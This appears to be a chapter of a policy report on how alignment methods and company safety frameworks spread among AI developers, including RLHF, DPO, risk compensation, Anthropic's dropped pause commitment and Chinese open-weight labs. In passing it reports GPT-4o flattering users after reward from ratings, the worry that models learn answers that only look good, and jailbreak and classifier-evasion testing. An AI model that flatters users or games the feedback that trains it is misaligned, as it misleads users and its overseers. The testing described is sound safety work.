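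The safety gains were less consistent. In tasks where the answer should have come only from the user's text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic because it followed instructions better.

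Ouyang and colleagues also measured the alignment tax. At first, RLHF lowered the model's scores on several tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the third step recovered most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests. The researchers warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and considered their results good news for RLHF.

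### Why competitors took it up

RLHF was cheap compared with building a model. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That leaves out the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues put the whole cost, including data and experiments, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

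OpenAI and DeepMind had also published the method in enough detail for others to copy, and some of the researchers moved between labs. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and led a team at OpenAI by the time of InstructGPT. Dario Amodei also worked on the 2017 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, where Amanda Askell had joined him by the time the InstructGPT paper came out.

Developers probably adopted RLHF mainly because it made their products better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists spillovers to rivals among the reasons AI companies invest too little in safety research. Spillovers matter less for a technique that also pleases customers. OpenAI could earn back its investment by selling a more helpful model, and each rival had the same reason to copy the technique, whatever it thought about the risks of AI.

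Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) shows how widely the method had spread. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and published both its training method and Llama 2's parameters. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) describes the same broad sequence, in which the model imitates good answers and then trains by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used automatic checks to reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, and a reward model for questions with no single correct answer.

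### The methods that followed

Constitutional AI (2022), a method from the safety-focused American lab Anthropic, replaced some of the human judgements with a model's. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, while AI judged which were less harmful. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, later reported using a constitutional AI approach for DeepSeek-V3, with the model's own judgements as the feedback.

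Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, removes the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the penalised reward in the third step of RLHF has a known best solution. In that solution, the reward for an answer equals β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* becomes

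P = σ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the 2017 method. A developer can now train the language model on the comparisons directly, by raising the probability of the answers people chose relative to those they rejected.

DeepSeek used DPO for its first large language model, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5. Meta chose it for Llama 3 (2024) over the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used, after finding that DPO needed less computing power and produced models that followed instructions better. The Stanford researchers who developed DPO had no frontier model and no competing product. This suggests that developers will adopt a technique from a group that doesn't compete with them at the frontier, at least when the technique saves them money.

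OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) is for models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI gives a model the text of its safety rules, collects answers in which the model works through the relevant ones, and then trains the model on those answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. A further round of reinforcement learning uses a judge model that can see the rules. OpenAI has used the method on its own reasoning models, including the open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025. Adoption by other companies is harder to trace, partly because many say little about how they train models to refuse.

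More recent model reports describe human comparisons as one ingredient among several. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) includes a reward model trained on human preferences, alongside automatic checks and AI judges. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback and Constitutional AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek used an AI judge with a separate marking scheme for each general prompt. All three developers train models towards a judgement of what makes a good answer, made by either a person or another model.

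### The same method with different aims

RLHF can train a model towards almost any preferences. Ouyang and colleagues openly stated that they had used the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and indirectly of OpenAI's customers. They noted that what a customer wants may be bad for users, for example a model that keeps them on the customer's platform for as long as possible. They had also told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and admitted that InstructGPT would usually follow an instruction even if the result could be harmful.

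The aim of human-feedback training can easily shift. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The method had worked as designed, but the ratings rewarded answers that people enjoyed at the time. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows a milder shift. Anthropic had developed the technique mainly to make models less harmful, while DeepSeek reported that it improved its model's results in subjective evaluations of quality.

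Alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value, so *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and other institutions acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. Companies have good reason to pay for the rest themselves.

RLHF probably lowered some everyday risks. A model that invents facts half as often is less likely to mislead its users, and later developers used the same steps to train models to refuse dangerous requests. There is much less reason to think it lowered the gravest risks. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a very capable system could learn to produce answers that only look good. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. More generally, the *International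 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

### Whether RLHF sped up the race

Some critics think RLHF made matters worse by making AI profitable sooner. Christiano, whom TIME calls one of the method's principal architects, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that he had never expected simple RLHF to be sufficient. He worked on it because many more ambitious proposals also train AI on costly human judgements, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. Debate, for example, uses a human judge's decisions to train the competing systems. Showing that simple RLHF worked would let researchers study its failures and build something better.

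He also doubted that RLHF had accelerated AI very much. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have had more and more reason to invent RLHF themselves. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He added that avoiding RLHF might have hidden how capable models were, making a later change more abrupt. But he didn't claim that all research on RLHF was good for safety, and thought each project should have to show that it addressed an important failure.

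ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and much of the discussion under his post was about how much RLHF had contributed to its success. One critic argued that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Those who disagreed credited the free and convenient chat interface, and thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training on good example dialogues.

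OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers without a reward model, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Some participants saw only a modest difference between the two, while others thought the newer model was clearly better at dialogue. The comparison may offer some evidence of RLHF's effect, but it can't settle the matter because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he thought too badly behaved to be a viable product. He took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on somebody else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

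The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5%. A participant on the other side accepted that figure and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would do disproportionate harm, because more of it would go directly into the race to build general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

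The strongest criticism is that if other developers would soon have invented RLHF anyway, the researchers who did it first deserve little blame for the acceleration but also little credit for the safety benefits. The reply in the thread was that doing something earlier, and in a different way, still matters. This is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A defence of RLHF therefore has to show that speeding up alignment research by a few weeks or months did more good than speeding up competition by the same amount did harm, and nobody has measured either effect.

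Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends the criticism to most practical alignment work. He compares it to the systems that stop a nuclear bomb from going off at random, arguing that without them nobody would build bombs and there would be no nuclear threat. He argues that alignment similarly makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, which speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. His argument is most convincing for techniques that fix faults customers notice. It applies less to research on failures that would appear only in much more capable systems, since fixing those does little to increase sales today.

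### When developers spend safety on speed

Even a technique that every developer adopts may leave the world no safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents this as a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

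Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a web app based on a model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology, and each decides how much risk to accept. Each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve, and accepting more risk raises that limit. A company with a more capable system gains more if no disaster happens.

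A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance less risky, so the risk would fall if companies kept performance where it was. But each company can now build a more capable system at the same risk, and it fears that its rivals will do so. Companies therefore give up some of the added safety for better performance, which economists call risk compensation. The model's central result is that competition can cancel the benefit of the breakthrough completely.

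This depends on how much room companies have to improve performance. In the model, they eventually reach a boundary beyond which further gains are too expensive to be practical. A company at the boundary can't trade extra safety for performance, so a breakthrough always lowers the risk. Companies far below the boundary can make that trade, so small breakthroughs may not lower the risk at all. It starts to fall only once safety has become cheap enough to bring companies up to the boundary.

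Safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies are already going as fast as they can, so a safer method makes them safer without speeding them up. Fairly careful companies are holding back, and a safer method gives them a reason to speed up.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows that a single lab with no rivals can behave in the same way. The lab chooses a level of capability *C*, given an amount of safety work *S* that others have done. It wants to maximise

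(chance of survival) × (C + k)

where *k* is how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. To see what happens, suppose that the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which is one simple way to make survival less likely with more capability and more likely with more safety work. The lab's best choice is then C = S − k, or no AI at all if *S* is below *k*. If *k* is 1, the results are:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
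|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

Every increase in safety work makes survival less likely if capability has no limit, because the lab responds by building something more dangerous. When capability is limited, more safety work lowers the chance of survival at first but eventually raises it. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, since airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

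These extreme results come from simple assumptions. In the model by Trager and his co-authors, a breakthrough can leave total risk higher than before only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. But the model ignores the possibility that safer methods lead to inventions that push the boundary outwards, which would allow some risk compensation even for companies that had reached it. Estimates of the offset vary between models, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* a faster race cancels only part of the gain. *Information in risky technology races*, which describes a related model, warns readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including its own.

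Some experimental evidence supports the behaviour these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to what their opponents had done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that trailing developers would be especially tempted to use a safety gain to catch up, though a laboratory game has far lower stakes than a real race.

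*Notes on risk compensation* suggests RLHF as a possible real case of risk compensation, because more reliable models may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. The history fits this reasonably well. A chatbot that often insulted users or made up facts would have been hard to sell, and RLHF partly fixed these problems. But companies were also gaining computing power and money at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the later speed came from RLHF.

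The same question now applies to new techniques. Anthropic's training delay means at least one developer is building less than it could. In the model, a modest safety improvement is most likely to lead to faster development when a developer is holding back like this. A technique that solved only part of the problem could end the delay early and leave the risk about the same.

Risk compensation may undermine research that reveals danger less than research that makes safety easier to achieve. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that much technical safety work helps people agree on how high the risk is. Without such agreement, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. A test that exposes a hidden fault gives that developer a reason to slow down, while a safeguard that is easier to apply mostly gives it a reason to continue.

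## Company safety frameworks and how far other developers followed

Developers had a commercial reason to copy RLHF because it made their products better. They have much less reason to copy a safety framework, which is a published policy that ties a developer's safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models. Following one costs money and can delay or stop a product. Safety frameworks are therefore a harder test of Anthropic's idea that one lab can improve the others by setting an example.

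Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part of its framework, a promise to pause if its safeguards were not good enough.

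### How a safety framework works

A developer starts by naming a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way. It tests new models for that ability and lists the safeguards that a model with the ability would need. It may also promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held in early 2025, Amodei compared these to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's 2025 rules on weapons worked like this:

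1. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Anthropic ran full tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge.
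3. A model over the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model.
4. If Anthropic couldn't apply these at once, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and it would not train equally capable models until its security was good enough.

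Anthropic had stated the last step less directly in 2023, when it wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic (2026) thinks the policy worked well inside the company. The need to meet ASL-3 pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that a model would help somebody make a weapon, either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the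 time they end.

Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. That case is hard to make when a company isn't sure whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

### When the others followed

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months of Anthropic's policy "the other companies all followed suit". The dates only partly support him:

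| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta | February 2025 | about 17 months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | about 17 and 23 months |

His claim is accurate for OpenAI, somewhat overstated for Google DeepMind, and wrong for Meta and xAI. In 2026 Anthropic made the narrower claim that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

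This is still better evidence for the race to the top than Amodei's stories about recruitment, because it involves a practice with a known date that named rivals later adopted. It is harder to show that they adopted it because of Anthropic's example. METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had published a framework. By May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, had also published a paper proposing that developers test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to train and release them.

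Governments were also pressing developers for safety commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies, including how they would manage risk as their models became more capable. OpenAI said in October that it was working on such a policy, a month after Anthropic had published one. Given the short gap, OpenAI had probably begun some work before Anthropic published, though Anthropic may well have influenced the form of OpenAI's policy and how quickly OpenAI finished it.

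The later frameworks look much more like a response to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Of the sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the days around the Paris summit. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same number in December.

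If Anthropic's example had been the main reason companies published frameworks, they would probably have kept publishing them at times other than around the deadline. The deadline also had limited force, because nobody could punish a company for missing it. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and at least eight of the twenty had still not published a framework.

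Anthropic's influence on the content of the frameworks is easier to see. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Its example probably gave governments a specific kind of document to ask for, and they then got a wider group of companies to produce one.

### What they copied

METR compared the twelve frameworks by looking for nine elements. Meta and xAI published at almost the same time, but they adopted different parts:

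| Element | Companies (of 12) | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Yes | No |
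| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Yes | No |

Every company adopted the elements that leave it the most freedom, such as a plan to update the policy, but fewer adopted those most likely to delay a product. Only six companies adopted all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

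METR recorded whether each element was present, and a company could qualify with very little. NVIDIA counts as having conditions for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though it doesn't say when a pause would be necessary. OpenAI has much more detailed rules, but its chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on deployment and can accept the remaining risk.

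The frameworks also cover misuse more than alignment. Nearly all of them cover weapons or hacking. In METR's list of the dangers each framework covers, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly include misalignment or loss of control, and six companies include the automation of AI research. So the part of Anthropic's example that other developers followed most widely, planning for misuse, would do little to protect people from a model pursuing its own goals.

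Meta's framework has two main thresholds. Meta will not release a model that provides significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and it will stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it can't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its model adds nothing new if another company has already released one with the same ability. Its thresholds would then become easier to stay below as its competitors became more careless. The framework also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

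xAI uses numbers instead. It will deploy a model if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than they can check a promise to use good judgement, but the limits are loose. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions at random, somebody who tried 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model could also meet the honesty limit while lying in 49% of the tests.

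The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to measure practice more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. A panel of independent experts then graded each company, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. Anthropic scored 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+), Google DeepMind 2.08 (C), xAI 1.17 (D) and Meta 1.10 (D).

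Meta's framework had all nine of METR's elements and xAI's had six, yet Meta scored slightly lower on the index. The gap is too small to mean much, but both scored far below companies whose frameworks have the same headings as Meta's. The index relies on public information and a voluntary survey, so it partly measures openness. The grades also depend on the experts' judgement, and nobody knows how closely they track the chance of a disaster. Even so, the grades are a good reason not to measure the spread of Anthropic's practices by counting published frameworks.

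### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out that the new version, 3.0, no longer includes this commitment. Anthropic did keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

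The old promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said it could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI included a similar exception in its April 2025 framework. Companies may copy each other's exceptions as readily as their safeguards, or competition may push them all in the same direction.

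Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

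The fact that rivals won't stop isn't enough to support this argument. In the earlier example with five dangerous systems, the chance of at least one disaster was 38.3% if only one developer used the safety technique. If that developer drops out and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 34.4%, because there is one fewer dangerous system. Its departure makes the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other four rises from 10% to more than about 11.4%. That could happen if its research and example were keeping the others safer. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause therefore depends on the same influence over rivals as its argument for being at the frontier. A short pause would probably reduce that influence much less than leaving for good.

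Another of Anthropic's reasons was that one company may be unable to provide some of the stronger safeguards. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security good enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

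### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but protection against theft by most state-backed attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining its reasons for continuing. If those reasons depend heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself.

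The promise to delay survives in a narrower form. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
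| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead if the top position keeps changing every few weeks. Its commitment to match careful competitors is also fragile, because one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four relevant competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably safe (an invented figure), there would be only a 41% chance that all four were. If every developer made its caution conditional in this way, they could all be waiting for each other to be cautious first.

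The last commitment is modest but more likely to apply, because it requires only a better safeguard that isn't too burdensome, not a clear lead or good behaviour from everyone. This suggests that researchers who want Anthropic to use their technique should keep its alignment tax low and get a competitor to use it first.

### Criticism and Anthropic's answers

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. The policy change is also somewhat at odds with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for cases where competitors were careless.

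Williams and Freund were at first rather negative too. They thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning that could prompt other companies and governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the danger and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

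They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. If they are right, dropping the promise reduced safety less than it seemed to, but the promise had also been a weaker example for rivals than it seemed.

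Anthropic has since tried to answer some of the criticism. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. METR has reviewed the part of the first Risk Report on automated research, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers and comparing it with outside participants' efforts in its bug bounties. This is useful progress, but Anthropic set the goal itself and made its own assessment that the goal had been met.

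The training delay in November 2026 is the best evidence that Anthropic may slow down without a rule requiring it to. But Amodei described the six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has not yet shown what it would do in the harder case its old promise covered, in which a model had become dangerous, the safeguards weren't ready, and stopping might let a rival take the lead.

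### From company policy to state law

Anthropic hoped from the start that frameworks like its own would inform legislation, and its example may have had its most lasting effect there. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that most measures to manage AI risk are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into legal requirements.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and test capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft, and review the risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic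 risks from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it puts similar duties on companies of the same size, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Illinois legislators took up the same general approach in SB 315.

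These laws can impose obligations that Anthropic's example could not. Meta and xAI took about 17 months to publish frameworks and could have abandoned them at any time. SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to have a framework, and the state can sue a developer that ignores its own rules. Employees who report serious dangers also have legal protection.

However, the laws in California and New York leave the most important decisions to the companies. A developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so a weak framework can be legal. Neither state requires a developer to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the promise had been in that document, Anthropic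 could have removed it, because California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Enforcing companies' own promises may also encourage them to promise less, because a developer could face a penalty for missing a strict safeguard it committed to, but not for leaving that safeguard out of its framework. The effect may be small for now, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. Larger penalties would strengthen this effect unless legislators also set a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

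Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation with stronger requirements, including mandatory testing and limits on the speed of development. A weak federal law could make things worse if it overrode state laws. As thezvi notes, Amodei opposes any broad override and wants his proposals to be a minimum.

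## Safety work at Chinese open-weight developers

Anthropic's example puts little pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which seldom compete with American labs for staff. But they can read nearly all published alignment research, so their behaviour is a good test of whether publishing it is enough to get other developers to use it.

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods. He was less optimistic about its incentives to do so. He argued that among Western companies, a careful developer makes careless ones look bad to regulators, and the threat of a law often improves their behaviour. He didn't expect this to work between the United States and China, because no legislature can bind developers in both countries.

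DeepSeek adopted RLHF and constitutional AI, but tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards against misuse do less to please customers. The Chinese developers also publish the weights (trained parameters) of many of their models, which lets other people remove the developers' safeguards.

### How far they trail the frontier

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test Chinese models themselves. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. CAISI (2026) had already tested V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and it assessed GLM-5.2 similarly in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October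 hacking result for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on long attacks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on long attacks |
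| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's headline range slightly overstates how well DeepSeek did. The short tasks were 70 separate exercises, with five attempts at each. The long attack was on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

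The choice of benchmarks matters even more. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro performs as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare a model for. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 44% on CAISI's private software test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

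CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the function that DPO also uses to turn a difference into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time as V4 Pro, scored 1,260, while V4 Pro scored 800. So on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Eight months is a large difference in ability at the current rate of progress.

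It is less clear whether the Chinese developers are catching up. The gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released in most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag of open models has risen slightly from three months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did better at hacking than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. On average it got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

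If a lab finds a dangerous failure in a frontier model today, a Chinese developer will probably have a similarly capable model within four to eight months. A published fix can still protect people from that model if the developer is willing and able to use it by then.

### What the developers publish

DeepSeek published a fairly detailed safety evaluation of R1 in a September 2025 *Nature* paper. It tested R1 on several public safety benchmarks and its own set of risky questions, and tried to jailbreak the model. DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It reported much better results when a separate system screened conversations for risky content. It also acknowledged that people could retrain the open model to weaken its protections.

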